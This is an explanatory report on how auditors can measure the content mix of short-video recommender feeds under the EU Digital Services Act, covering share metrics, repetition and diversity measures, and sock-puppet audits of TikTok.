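# Measuring What Short-Video Feeds Recommend for Regulatory Audits

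## How short-video feeds choose videos, and who audits them

A short-video feed is a continuous stream of clips that a platform's software, called the recommender, picks and orders for each user. The user swipes to see the next clip. TikTok's For You feed is the best-known example. Others include Instagram Reels, YouTube Shorts and, in China, Kuaishou's feed, which is one of the largest. On older social networks, people built their feeds by choosing friends and accounts to follow. TikTok starts instead with what it infers from behaviour, such as how long someone watches a video. The recommender therefore determines nearly everything a user sees, including the content mix, meaning how a feed divides among categories such as cooking, football, politics or videos about loneliness.

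TikTok says that more than a billion people use it every month. *Dual-Rerank* (Zhang, Qian and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Kuaishou engineers, reports that Kuaishou has over 400 million daily users and a library of tens of billions of videos. Scrolling through a system that size cannot show anyone the mix of videos it recommends, so the mix has to be measured. EU law now requires the largest platforms to assess what their recommenders do, which presupposes that such measurement is possible.

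### From billions of videos to the next one

According to TikTok's introduction to its recommendation system, the process starts with moderation. Automated systems and human moderators check each upload, remove videos that break the platform's rules, and bar some others from the For You feed because they don't suit a broad audience. The recommender then retrieves a large set of candidates for a particular user from the remaining videos. TikTok doesn't say how many, but *Better Rankers, Worse Retrievers* (2026) puts the number at roughly a hundred to a thousand in the standard industry design. Platforms narrow the pool first because scoring tens of billions of videos in detail at every swipe would take far too long.

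Other models then estimate how likely the user is to like, comment on, share, skip or finish each candidate video, follow its author, or watch it for a certain time. The recommender combines these estimates into one score per video and sorts the videos from highest to lowest.

How the estimates combine matters a great deal for the mix, and TikTok doesn't publish that part. The nearest thing to a public answer is an internal document that The New York Times reported on in 2021. The newsletter article *What Makes TikTok Tick* reads its formula as a sum of predicted actions, each multiplied by what the action is worth to the company:

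$$\text{score} = P_{\text{like}}V_{\text{like}} + P_{\text{comment}}V_{\text{comment}} + E_{\text{playtime}}V_{\text{playtime}} + P_{\text{play}}V_{\text{play}}$$

Here each P is a predicted probability, E is the expected viewing time, and each V is a value that the company sets. The Times did not define the terms, so this reading is an inference, and the current formula may be quite different. An invented example still shows how such a formula ranks videos. In it, a like is worth 1 point and each second of viewing is worth 0.05. A joke that a user has a 10% chance of liking and would watch for 10 seconds scores 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6. A tearful monologue that the same user has a 2% chance of liking but would watch for 40 seconds scores 0.02 + 2 = 2.02, so it plays first.

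After sorting the videos, TikTok compares the top ones and replaces some that are too alike, for example because they use the same sound. It also applies fixed rules at various points. Feeds must include creators from the user's region, and videos from account holders under 16 never qualify. TikTok's outline contains no target for how much of a feed should be politics or sadness. The mix results from a very large number of separate rankings, each optimized for one user's next reaction.

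Platforms keep changing how they choose videos. He, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *An End-to-End Multi-objective Ensemble Ranking Framework for Video Recommendation*, describe how Kuaishou replaced a hand-written scoring formula with a trained model. They judged the result by a 1.39% rise in time spent in the app and a 0.196% rise in a seven-day measure of user retention. Kuaishou has also built OneRec, a single generative model that handles both retrieval and ranking and outputs the videos directly. *A Survey on Generative Recommendation* (2025) puts its running cost at 10.6% of the older pipeline's, which gives other companies a strong reason to copy it. Auditors may find no scoring formula or weights to inspect in such a system, but they can still count impressions, the individual showings of one video to one user, whatever software produced them.

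### Signals and the loop

Researchers divide the signals a user gives the recommender into explicit ones, such as likes, follows and taps on "Not Interested", and implicit ones, such as watching a clip to the end or swiping past it. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (Kaplan, Patel and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier experiment in which following an account and watch time changed the feed most. TikTok (2023) says that finishing a longer video counts for more than a weak indicator such as the viewer and creator living in the same country, and that language and device settings carry less weight. The recommender also uses other people's behaviour. If a stranger engaged with two videos that a user also engaged with, it may offer that user a third from the stranger's history.

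Using the app always produces implicit signals, such as watch time, that are hard to interpret. Someone who keeps watching a video because it distresses them can produce the same watch time as someone who enjoys it.

A new user's feed starts with topics they pick at sign-up or, if they pick none, with generally popular videos. Their first likes, comments and replays shape the next batch, and their reactions to each batch shape the one after it. Because users can react only to videos the recommender has already chosen, a small early lean towards one subject can bring more videos on it, which gives users more chances to watch them and can strengthen the lean. A run of similar recommendations that grows this way is called a rabbit hole. The European Commission, the EU's executive, based its case on this loop when it preliminarily found TikTok in breach of EU law in November 2026 (*Commission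 preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*).

In its 2023 post, TikTok acknowledges that personalisation risks "an increasingly homogenous stream of videos". It says that the feed generally won't show two videos in a row with the same sound or creator, and that it sometimes inserts videos unrelated to the user's interests. But ten videos about heartbreak would pass a check on sound and creator alone if each had a different sound and creator. TikTok can be right that it interrupts repetition, and the Commission can be right that repetition builds up. Their disagreement is then about how much of the feed is repetitive.

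Users have some control over their feeds. *Control your scroll*, a leaflet from the New Zealand online-safety organisation Netsafe, lists a setting for turning topics up or down, keyword filters, a button that refreshes the feed and a "Not Interested" option. Kaplan and colleagues tested "Not Interested" with software-run accounts on TikTok's mobile app. The accounts first watched every video on one topic (cooking, fitness or sports betting) among 200 recommendations. For the next 200, some accounts skipped videos on that topic and others marked them "Not Interested". Both methods reduced how often the topic appeared. Marking videos usually worked better, although TikTok hides the option behind a long press or inside the share menu. When accounts went back to watching the topic in a third round, many feeds filled up with it again, more often for cooking and fitness than for betting.

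A critic could read that last result as evidence that the feed pulls people back into a habit they tried to drop. TikTok could answer that the accounts had gone back to watching and the feed responded. The experiment measures the relapse well but doesn't show whether the feed or the accounts' own viewing caused it, and the same ambiguity affects almost any measurement of a personalised feed.

### Why the mix became a public question

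According to the digital rights group EFF, Romania's constitutional court annulled a presidential vote after civil society groups accused TikTok of amplifying one candidate and the intelligence services alleged influence operations. The European Commission then opened proceedings over TikTok's recommender. In the United States, hundreds of lawsuits allege that platforms' designs, including their recommenders, harm minors' mental health. Common Sense Media's *Recommended Content in TikTok* warns parents that many children get news from TikTok, where some top search results are false or misleading.

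These complaints are about quantity, even when nobody states one. A library of billions of videos will contain some falsehoods and many sad songs. People mostly object to how many of these videos reach which users, and how many come in a row, rather than to one video reaching one user.

The EU's main response is the Digital Services Act (DSA). Its heaviest duties apply to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the Union, once the Commission has designated them, as it did TikTok on 25 April 2023. At least once a year, these companies must identify and assess their services' systemic risks, including the effects of recommender design on elections, minors and mental well-being (Article 34). They must take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against those risks (Article 35) and undergo an independent compliance audit at least once a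 year, at their own expense (Article 37). They must also give regulators the data needed to check compliance, and give approved ("vetted") researchers data for studying systemic risks (Article 40).

### Three kinds of audit

People use the word "audit" for three exercises that differ in who does the work and what they can see.

**The platform's own risk assessment** is written by the people with the best data. TikTok's engineers can in principle count every impression, but the published reports contain little of this data. Chapman and Steinberg (2026), in *Measuring Risk*, found that TikTok's 2025 assessment sorts its risks into illegal content, youth safety and online engagement, misinformation and civic integrity, and fundamental rights, and treats the recommender as a risk across all of them. They also found that the first two years of assessments, across platforms, included no metrics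 for whether safety measures work. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL, 2026) reports that TikTok rates its remaining risk to fundamental rights as "Medium" without showing the assessment behind the rating.

Internal documents from the American lawsuits suggest that platforms do measure compulsive and late-night use. Chapman and Steinberg describe detailed company tracking of both, and a TikTok rule that initially allowed new screen-time tools to cut usage by no more than 5%. The company that holds the data also has a reason to avoid unfavorable findings.

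**The independent auditor's report** is written by an outside firm that the platform chooses and pays. *Doing Audits Right?* (Sekwenz, Gsenger and colleagues, 2025) names KPMG, EY and Deloitte among the firms that do this work. To limit the conflict of interest, Article 37 bars fees that depend on the result and excludes any firm that sold the platform related non-audit services in the previous 12 months. No academic has the auditor's level of access to the platform's data, staff and premises. The report gives an opinion on each obligation, "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative", and the platform must publish it, minus confidential material, within three months of receiving it.

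Auditors check compliance, so a firm could conclude that TikTok had assessed its risks diligently without measuring what fraction of anyone's feed was about self-harm. Sekwenz and colleagues argue that auditors should have to spot-check samples of actual content for each risk. The Commission's detailed audit rules already mention sampling but leave much of the method to the auditor.

In **outside testing**, researchers create test accounts that imitate users and record what the recommender shows them, as Kaplan and colleagues did. Others ask real users to request their viewing records from the platform and share them. Regulators can run similar tests and, under Article 40, can also demand the platform's data and an explanation of how its recommender works. Outsiders choose their own questions and aren't paid by the platform, but their data is limited. A few dozen test accounts can't represent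 all users, and volunteers who donate their data may not resemble everyone else. Vetted researchers can apply for much better data, but a platform may ask the national regulator to amend a request that would, for example, expose trade secrets.

All three exercises would be stronger with a trustworthy figure for the content mix. A platform could report it in its risk assessment, an auditor could test it, and an outside team could compare it with its own estimate. This depends on whether anyone can measure the mix well enough.

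How accurate a measurement has to be depends on its use. A company deciding whether a change to its recommender made things better or worse can work with a rough estimate, as long as it makes the estimate the same way each time. A regulator needs more than a rough estimate. None of the four DSA articles specifies what share of a feed is too much, so a percentage alone doesn't establish a breach, and an auditor has to say what the figure should have been and why. Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, gives the maximum fine under the DSA as 6% of global annual revenue, so a platform has a strong incentive to dispute what the regulator counted as a sad video, whether its test accounts behaved like real teenagers, and how much of the result the users had chosen for themselves.

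## What counts as a share of the feed

To measure how much of a feed is sad, an auditor has to divide one number by another, and several pairs of numbers are reasonable. The choice of pair can more than double the result, even when auditors use the same records and agree on which videos are sad.

### Four shares from the same records

Suppose an auditor has a list of every impression for $U$ users. User $u$ saw $n_u$ videos. For the $i$-th of them, $y_{ui}$ is 1 if the video belongs to the category and 0 if it doesn't, and $t_{ui}$ is the number of seconds the user watched. $V$ is the set of different videos in the list, and $V_c$ is the part of that set in the category. The auditor can then calculate:

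$$S_{\text{impressions}} = \frac{\sum_u \sum_i y_{ui}}{\sum_u n_u} \qquad\qquad S_{\text{time}} = \frac{\sum_u \sum_i t_{ui}\,y_{ui}}{\sum_u \sum_i t_{ui}}$$

$$S_{\text{users}} = \frac{1}{U}\sum_u \frac{\sum_i y_{ui}}{n_u} \qquad\qquad S_{\text{distinct}} = \frac{|V_c|}{|V|}$$

A share of the feed can mean the share of all showings, the share of all viewing time, the average of users' individual shares, or the share of different videos, counting each video once however often it played.

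Suppose user A sees 100 videos, 10 of them sad, and user B sees 400, 200 of them sad. Both watch sad videos for 30 seconds and other videos for 10. Together they saw 210 sad videos out of 500, so the impression share is 42%. A's own share is 10% and B's is 50%, so the average user's share is 30%. The sad videos took 210 × 30 = 6,300 seconds and the others took 290 × 10 = 2,900, so the watch-time share is 6,300 out of 9,200, or 68%. A critic could publish 68% and the platform 30%, and both figures would be correct for the same data.

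The impression share exceeds the average user's share because B supplies 80% of the impressions. Heavy users dominate any count of showings. The watch-time share is higher still because people stay longer on sad videos. If $S$ is the impression share and $r$ is the average time on a sad video divided by the average time on any other, then

$$S_{\text{time}} = \frac{rS}{rS + 1 - S}$$

With $r = 3$ and $S = 0.42$ this gives 68% again.

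The share of distinct videos depends on how far the two feeds overlap. If the feeds have all of A's sad videos in common and nothing else, the list holds 490 different videos, 200 of them sad, or 41%. If they instead have all 90 of A's other videos in common, the figure is 210 out of 410, or 51%. Most of this overlap comes from different users seeing the same video, since one person rarely sees a video twice. *You Don't Bring Me Flowers* (2025) found that repeats made up 2.6% of the videos its users watched. *SILC* (2026), a study of video delivery, gathered the histories of 100 TikTok users, which held 3.9 million different videos. Play counts for the 2.65 million that still had metadata follow a Pareto distribution, in which a small minority of videos gets much of the viewing. A distinct-video share gives a hit and a clip with one viewer the same weight, so it describes what people upload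 better than what they see.

Watch time comes closest to measuring what takes up a user's time, but it is an awkward measure of a recommender because the user influences whether a video the recommender selects plays for three seconds or thirty. The median video in the *SILC* histories ran for 23 seconds and a quarter ran for a minute or more, so a category of long videos can take up a large share of watch time with few impressions. Outside auditors may also have to estimate watch time. Amnesty International's *Dragged Into the Rabbit Hole* (2025) inferred it from the gap between one video and the next, treated any gap over five minutes as the end of a session, and ignored the last video of each session.

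### When a video counts as seen

Large platforms already publish impression shares for content that breaks their rules. Meta's *Prevalence* defines this share as the estimated views of violating content divided by all estimated views. Meta counts views rather than posts because a post might reach nobody or a million people. It says it assumes that harm grows in proportion to views. Under that assumption, one person seeing a hundred self-harm videos is as bad as a hundred people seeing one each, but critics of rabbit holes argue that the concentrated exposure is worse.

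A category's measured share of the feed depends on what counts as a view. In Meta's *Widely Viewed Content Report*, a Facebook post counts as viewed once it has covered half the screen for a quarter of a second. YouTube (2026) changed its rule on 24 August 2026. A view now counts from the first frame, and the old kind of view, which required a click or watching past the opening seconds, is now called an "engaged view". Suppose YouTube starts playing 1,000 videos, 100 of them sad, and viewers stay past the opening seconds for 80 of the sad ones and 540 of the rest. The sad share is 80 out of 620, or 13%, by the old definition and 10% by the new one. An auditor who compared July with September without noticing the change would report a drop in sad videos even if the feed had stayed the same.

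The numerator can also change. Google's *Transparency Report* estimates the share of YouTube views that go to rule-breaking videos, excluding spam. According to Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes*, this rate rose slightly because the company tightened its gambling rules in early 2025.

### What an average hides

Tennessee's lawsuit against Meta depends partly on the difference between counting views and counting users. The Tennessee Attorney General's *Civil Enforcement Complaint* compares two Instagram figures. Meta reported that 0.05% to 0.06% of views were of content that broke its bullying rules. In an internal Meta survey from roughly the same time, 28.3% of users said they had witnessed bullying on Instagram in the past seven days. According to the complaint, the figures differ because most of what users see as bullying doesn't break Meta's rules.

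The difference in units alone would produce a wide gap, though. The *SILC* donors saw an average of 332 TikTok videos a day, or about 2,300 a week. If 0.055% of impressions were bullying and they fell at random, someone who saw that many videos would see at least one bullying video in a week with probability $1 - (1 - 0.00055)^{2324}$, about 72%. So most users could see bullying every week even if it made up a tiny share of views. A former Meta engineering director testified that he believed the company's leaders favoured the prevalence figure because it gave a distorted picture of safety.

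The same impression share is more worrying when it is concentrated in a few users' feeds than when it is scattered randomly. A 2% share could mean that each of 1,000 users sees two sad videos in every hundred, or that 40 users have feeds that are half sad and the other 960 see none. *Towards an Automated Framework to Audit Youth Safety on TikTok* (2025) gives a small example of uneven exposure. Fewer than 10% of the videos that its adult and youth test accounts saw while scrolling were harmful, but the figures for two of the youth accounts were about 14% and 25%.

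The simplest remedy is to report the proportion of users whose own share exceeds some threshold $\tau$:

$$H(\tau) = \frac{1}{U}\,\bigl|\{u : s_u > \tau\}\bigr|$$

where $s_u$ is user $u$'s share. With a threshold of 25%, the two invented populations score 0% and 4%. The auditor has to defend the threshold and also set a minimum feed length, because someone who opened the app once and saw four videos, two of them sad, would otherwise count as a heavy case.

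Some researchers use the median user as their threshold. *Simulating Filter Bubble on Short-video Recommender System with Large Language Model Agents* (2025) counts a user as being in a filter bubble, meaning a feed narrowed to few subjects, if they have seen fewer categories than the median user. *A Large-scale Dataset with Behavior, Attributes, and Content of Mobile Short-video Platform* (2025) also compares each user with the median. This is a poor choice for a regulator because at most half of all users can ever fall below a median, and if every feed lost half its categories, the proportion in a bubble would stay the same. Feed length also affects this measure. In the second paper, the bubble rate rose over a week among people who watched fewer than three videos a day and stayed stable among the rest, but someone who sees two videos a day can't cover many categories whatever the recommender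 does.

### Runs and change over time

The European Commission's case concerns "endless and repeated exposure" to subjects such as sadness, isolation and body image. None of the four shares can measure repetition, because shuffling a feed leaves them all unchanged. If User B's 200 sad videos alternated with the 200 others, the longest run of sad videos would be one. If they all arrived in one block, it would be 200. If the order were random, it would be about eight, so an auditor who found eight sad videos in a row in B's feed would have found only what a 50% share produces by chance.

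*Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok* (Baumann, Arora and colleagues, 2025) separates the share of matching videos in a feed from their tendency to clump together. The researchers ran test accounts that rewatched and liked videos on an assigned subject and followed the creators, then coded each feed as a string of 1s (matching videos) and 0s (other videos). In the gaming accounts, the next video was about gaming 68.4% of the time after a gaming video and 67% of the time after a non-gaming video, so gaming videos barely clumped together. Runs of gaming videos averaged about three videos because two thirds of the feed was gaming. Food videos clumped slightly more, with corresponding figures of 56% and 49.7%.

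One misclassified video cuts a long run in two, so a useful second measure is the largest number of matching videos in any 50 in a row, which is less sensitive to such errors. The Washington Post applied 50-video windows to the viewing histories of nearly 900 US users, as The Philadelphia Inquirer's *TikTok’s mental health ‘rabbit hole’?* (2025) reported. For each video on a topic, the Post compared how many videos on that topic the user saw in the previous 50 and the next 50, and whether the user watched or skipped it. Undoing the effect of one fully watched video took 2.2 skips for mental health and 1.3 for cats or politics. TikTok called the method incomplete and said it didn't reflect how the system works.

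Windows like these are relevant to the legal test. Isola (2026) argues in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* that a safeguard against what TikTok calls "Concentrated Content" works if it reduces how often, and for how long, users get harmful runs of similar videos. TikTok's main safeguard, which it calls dispersion, is to break up runs of similar videos. Isola points out that part of TikTok's evidence is a count of videos it removed for breaking its rules, which can't show whether anyone still gets a fifth permitted video on the same theme.

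A single average also hides when a feed changes. In their experiment, Baumann and colleagues tracked the change with a moving average, which is the share within a window that slides along the feed. Gaming recommendations began to climb after about 66 videos on average and food after 140, so an audit that stopped at 50 videos would have missed most of the effect.

Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, followed test accounts for up to 15 days in half-hour blocks and tracked three ratios. The first compares videos on all the account's interests with all other videos, the second compares videos on the polarising topic with videos on cooking, their neutral topic, and the third compares videos for and against a position. Suppose 100 recommendations contain 5 political videos, 5 cooking videos and 90 others, and a week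 later the numbers are 40, 40 and 20. Videos on the account's interests have risen from 10% of the feed to 80%, but the balance between politics and cooking hasn't changed. The feed has therefore drifted towards politics by the first ratio but not by the second.

### Variety, and distance from past interests

Other measures describe the whole content mix instead of one category. *Quantifying the Potential to Escape Filter Bubbles* (2025) lists two common ones. Category coverage is the number of categories in a feed divided by the number available. Entropy also reflects how evenly the feed divides:

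$$E_u = -\sum_c f_{uc} \log f_{uc}$$

Here $f_{uc}$ is the proportion of user $u$'s feed in category $c$. Entropy is zero for a feed with only one category and highest when every category has an equal share. In *PersonaAct* (2026), simulated users scrolled Bilibili, Kuaishou and Douyin, TikTok's Chinese counterpart, and the entropy of their feeds fell as they watched more.

Entropy depends on the sizes of the categories, not on what they contain. With only two categories, sad and other, A's feed has an entropy of 0.47 bits and B's has 1 bit, the maximum. By this measure B's feed, half of which is sad, is the more varied. Finer categories reduce the problem but don't remove it, because a feed that is 90% cooking has the same entropy as one that is 90% self-harm if the rest is divided in the same way.

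A narrow feed might also be what its user wants, so *Calibrated Recommendations* (Steck, 2018) compares recommendations with the user's own history. In its example, a viewer who has watched 70 romance films and 30 action films should expect recommendations in about those proportions. A recommender trained for accuracy tends to favor romance more heavily. If it knows only the 70:30 split, guessing romance every time is right 70% of the time, while guessing in proportion is right 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time. The most accurate list is therefore all romance, and the user's main interest crowds out the lesser ones without anyone intending it.

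Steck measured the gap with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another:

$$C_{KL} = \sum_g p(g)\log\frac{p(g)}{\tilde q(g)}, \qquad \tilde q(g) = 0.99\,q(g) + 0.01\,p(g)$$

Here $p(g)$ is genre $g$'s proportion of the user's history and $q(g)$ its proportion of the recommendations. Mixing a small amount of $p$ into $q$ keeps the result finite when a genre is missing from the recommendations. For the 70:30 viewer, a 70:30 list scores 0, an 80:20 list scores 0.028 and an all-romance list scores 1.13.

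The formula gives a high score when a feed drops an old interest and a low score when it adds a new one, which is the reverse of what a regulator needs. Someone whose history is all cooking and whose feed becomes 30% sad videos scores only 0.35, though the shift is also 30 percentage points. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, which *Popularity Bias in Recommendation* (2020) uses in place of KL, averages the distances of $p$ and $q$ from their midpoint and gives 0.12 in both cases. Neither number shows which category grew, so an auditor should also report the plain difference in share.

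The harder problem is that the recommender helped shape the user's history. If a month of sad recommendations has made someone's history half sad, a half-sad feed scores a perfect 0. Steck warned that calibrated recommendations can keep a user in a filter bubble, and suggested blending $p$ with a broader distribution, such as the average over all users. The period chosen also matters because interests change, as *Beyond Static Calibration* (2024) stresses. A history that ends before the suspected rabbit hole began is the safer reference.

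### What to fix before counting

Saffari and Pierri (2026), in *Auditing Exposure to Harmful Content on TikTok using Multimodal Language Models*, show how much the measured share of harmful videos depends on where the auditor looks. Their test accounts posed as people aged 13, 16, 19 and 40 in France, Italy and Sweden. Scrolling in Italy produced the highest harmful share at every age, reaching 48.6% at age 19. Searching for harm-related keywords returned 35% to 56% harmful videos. In ten of the twelve combinations of country and age, that was 1.5 to 7.5 times the scrolling rate, so pooling search results with the For You feed gives a figure that describes neither. The model's labels matched those of native speakers only moderately, and its errors may differ between languages, so Italy's lead is less secure than the difference between scrolling and searching.

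The measured share also depends on the audit's date and the rule for matching videos to interests. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) found that the results of such audits hold only for a short time. It also found that about 36% of the videos recommended to its accounts matched the accounts' interests when compared by hashtag, but only 6% did when compared by creator.

An auditor should therefore write down the population, country, period, part of the app, category definition and unit before seeing any data. Otherwise it is easy to settle on whichever version gives the most striking result, and the platform's lawyers will say so. The unit should follow from the question:

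| Regulator's question | Quantity that answers it |
|---|---|
| How much election misinformation does the platform show people in total? | Share of impressions |
| How much of people's attention does a category take? | Share of watch time |
| What does a typical 15-year-old's feed contain? | Average of individual shares among users of that age |
| How many minors get a heavy dose of sad content? | Proportion of minors above a threshold |
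| Does dispersion break up repetition? | Longest run and densest window, compared with a shuffled copy of the same feed |
| Does watching one such video bring more? | Share in equal windows before and after it |
| Are feeds becoming narrower? | Entropy or category coverage over time |
| Has a feed moved beyond what its user used to watch? | Divergence from earlier history, with the change in each category's share |
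| How much of the material in circulation breaks the rules? | Share of distinct videos |

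## Test accounts that imitate users

Measuring any of these quantities starts with a list of impressions. The most direct way for an outsider to get one is to run test accounts, which many researchers call sock puppets. Their main advantage is that researchers can control how they differ. Unlike real users, two test accounts can differ in only one respect, such as the birth date given at sign-up, so a consistent difference between their feeds has one likely cause.

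### How an audit runs

The researcher first creates the accounts, each with its own name, email address and date of birth. TikTok infers location from the network address and, on phones, from GPS. The researcher therefore sends each account's traffic through a server in the place under study and fakes the GPS position on phones. Running automated accounts breaks TikTok's terms of service, but researchers at the Kempelen Institute in Bratislava argue in *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* that Article 40(12) of the DSA permits this when the research concerns systemic risks.

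The next step is seeding, which makes a blank account appear interested in a topic. Pecher and colleagues, also at the Kempelen Institute, had their accounts search TikTok for phrases such as "flat earth experiments", watch 25 matching videos to the end, like and bookmark them, and then stay idle for a day. Other researchers have each account watch a prepared list of videos, or skip seeding and have it react to whatever the feed offers.

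Seeding can fail, and the result looks just like a recommender that ignores interests. In *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections*, Yan and Wu therefore inspected the For You feeds of their left- and right-leaning accounts before using them, and confirmed that the training had worked for 17 of them. Selecting accounts this way was harmless because they were studying comments, but an audit of the feed itself would exaggerate personalisation if it kept only the accounts whose feeds had become personalised.

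The accounts then start watching. A simple script treats every video alike, for instance by watching ten seconds of each, which shows what the recommender does with an interest it picked up earlier. In model-driven viewing, a language model judges whether each video matches the account's interest, and the account watches, likes or skips it accordingly. These reactions set off the feedback loop between viewing and recommendation. If the model mislabels a video, the error distorts the tally and also sends the recommender the wrong signal.

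The software records every video the account receives, including those it skips, along with the order and time. Researchers can later label the videos only from the data it saved. Baumann and colleagues collected 128,148 impressions and had to drop 12% of them because the videos had no description or hashtags.

Finally, the researcher compares groups of accounts. The comparison needs to include some accounts that behave identically, because even they get different feeds. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* ran two such accounts side by side and compared their videos by Jaccard similarity, which is the number of hashtags two videos share divided by the total number of distinct hashtags across both. The average was only 10%. A difference between two groups means little unless it is larger than the difference between accounts that behaved identically.

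### Democratic and Republican feeds in 2024

*Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* (Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) used this method to test whether TikTok's feed treated the two parties' supporters alike. Every week from 30 April to early November 2024, the team opened 21 new accounts registered as 22- to 24-year-olds, each on its own Samsung phone, and located them in New York (reliably Democratic), Texas (reliably Republican) or Georgia (a swing state). Each state had three accounts leaning Democratic and three leaning Republican, and Georgia had three more with no political seeding. The team factory-reset the phones at the end of each week.

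Each partisan account spent its first day watching up to 400 videos, for a minute each, from eight channels chosen at random from its party's list. The researchers had matched the channels across parties by followers and likes so that neither party's accounts trained on more popular material. After a day's rest, the account scrolled the For You feed for six days, watching ten videos an hour for at most ten seconds each.

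The team attempted 567 runs and kept 323. *Auditing TikTok’s Algorithm During the Most Consequential Election of Our Lives*, a blog post about the project, describes runs lost to bot detection and dropped connections, including a stretch in late July and August when the Texas phones went offline and nobody could attend to them. The team paired each Democratic account with a Republican one from the same state and week, cut both feeds to the length of the shorter, and dropped pairs with fewer than 150 videos each, although their preregistered plan had set the minimum at 500. The remaining accounts had received 284,093 recommendations.

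Three language models then used the videos' English transcripts to identify political videos and classify each as supporting or opposing either party, or as neutral. Only 22.8% of the distinct videos had a transcript. Students watched a sample of the rest and found fewer political videos, but the partisan balance among these did not differ significantly. The partisan findings depend on 7,767 distinct videos with a clear stance, about 19% of those with transcripts.

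A video counts as co-partisan if it supports the account's own party or attacks the other, and as cross-partisan if it does the reverse. Republican accounts received about 11.5% more co-partisan content than Democratic accounts, and Democratic accounts received about 7.5% more cross-partisan content than Republican ones. Both figures are best read as percentage points. Democratic accounts saw videos attacking Democrats 14.2% of the time and videos praising Republicans 2.9% of the time, for a total of 17.1%. Republican accounts saw videos attacking Republicans 5.8% of the time and videos praising Democrats 2.3% of the time, for a total of 8.1%. The difference between the totals is nine points, close to the reported 7.5, while the relative increase is more than 100%.

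Republican and Democratic accounts saw the other party's praise for itself about equally often, so the cross-partisan gap comes almost entirely from attacks on Democrats. Videos about immigration, crime and foreign policy accounted for much of it. The cross-partisan videos shown to Republican accounts were concentrated on abortion.

To test whether engagement explained the Republican lean, the researchers simulated feeds by drawing from the videos their accounts had already seen, giving popular videos a higher chance of selection. They measured popularity by plays, likes, comments, shares, follower counts and combinations of these. The main text reports 48 versions of the test, while the methods section reports 39. All the versions produced a smaller Republican lean than the real feeds, and many produced a Democratic one, so public engagement figures don't fully explain the lean. But the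 pool held only videos that TikTok had already recommended, so it carried over any lean in that choice, and the test couldn't include watch time, which TikTok doesn't publish.

The seeding is also open to criticism. Eight of the 12 Democratic channels belonged to office holders, while the Republican list leaned towards independent creators. If TikTok groups users partly by the kind of creator they watch, the Republican accounts may have been grouped with fans of independent political commentators, and those commentators perhaps post more attacks. Ibrahim and colleagues accept that they cannot say whether the skew comes from the recommender's rules, the supply of videos or something else. They also surveyed 1,008 users, and Republicans more often reported seeing more content from their own side. This fits the result, but people's impressions of their feeds are a weak check on it. The study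 shows that the two sets of accounts got different political mixes of videos under comparable treatment.

It establishes much less about how much politics TikTok shows. The researchers scored each account's lean as a proportion of its political videos, so a feed with three political videos and a feed with three hundred could score the same. *Exposure to news and political content on TikTok* (Ge, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) measured the amount, using about 200 accounts around the same election and collecting over 217,000 distinct videos. Even accounts that engaged only with news and politics got, on average, fewer than 0.3 news videos and about 1.6 political videos per browsing session. Most election videos came from ordinary users rather than news organisations. A regulator worried about elections would need to know both the lean and the amount, because a lopsided mix matters more when it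 fills a larger part of the feed.

### How fast one subject takes over

The accounts in the Nature study gave the recommender a strong signal on the first day and then treated every video alike. Political videos surged after this seeding and then declined, but stayed above the level in the neutral accounts. Baumann and colleagues, whose study appeared in final form in EPJ Data Science in February 2026, skipped the seeding and had their accounts react to the feed from the first video.

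The study used 42 accounts in the United States between June and August 2024. A third looked for gaming videos, a third for food and a third for both. GPT-3.5 Turbo checked whether each video's description and hashtags matched the account's assigned interests. If they did, the account liked the video, watched it again one to three times and followed its creator. If not, the account moved on after playing 5% to 10% of the video. Most accounts watched about 500 videos a day for a week.

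The researchers used a change-point method, which looks for where the average of a sequence shifts, to find when each feed moved toward videos matching the account's interests. For accounts interested in both gaming and food, this happened after about 93 videos, later than for gaming accounts and sooner than for food accounts. Most feeds had shifted within 200 videos, which the researchers estimated to be an hour and a half of browsing. Over the whole run, matching videos made up 67.4% of the gaming feeds, 52.3% of the food feeds and 67.2% of the mixed feeds.

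Interpreting these shares requires a baseline. The researchers had planned to run accounts with no interests, but TikTok removed them, so they used two substitutes. One was the account's own share of matching videos before the turn, which may cover as few as a few dozen videos. The other was the subject's share in the feeds of accounts with the other interest. In five of the gaming feeds, for example, food made up 2.3% to 3.6% of videos, far below the food accounts' 52.3%. This gap is somewhat overstated because the gaming accounts skipped food videos and filled their feeds with gaming, leaving less food than an indifferent user would see.

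The accounts with two interests are the most useful to a regulator. They responded to gaming and food videos in the same way, but once the feed had settled, 49% of it was gaming and 18% was food. The recommender may favour gaming, or gaming videos may be more plentiful or easier to recognise, and the experiment can't separate these explanations. An uneven feed therefore doesn't prove that the user's interests are uneven.

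Even in the most concentrated feeds, about a third of the videos matched neither interest, which TikTok could fairly cite as evidence that the feed doesn't narrow completely to a user's interests. But matching videos tended to be longer, so they would make up a larger share of watch time than of impressions, even for someone who didn't rewatch them.

### Drift, and what cooking displaced

Gaming and food are harmless, and the researchers chose them partly because they are common enough for accounts to find. Pecher and colleagues tested whether feeds treat contested subjects the same way. They used US politics, vaccines, climate change and the theory that the earth is flat, with cooking as a neutral comparison. They gave each account a stance, for or against, and assigned the accounts US locations and ages from 18 to 24. The feeds showed the 68 accounts more than 80,000 different videos in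 total.

After seeding, the accounts scrolled for about an hour a day, 64 of them for 15 days and the other four for nine. GPT-4.1, which had labelled at least 90% of a test set correctly, classified each video from its description and a transcript of its audio. If the video matched the account's subject and stance, or was about cooking, the account watched it in full, liked it and bookmarked it. It skipped all other videos after a second or two.

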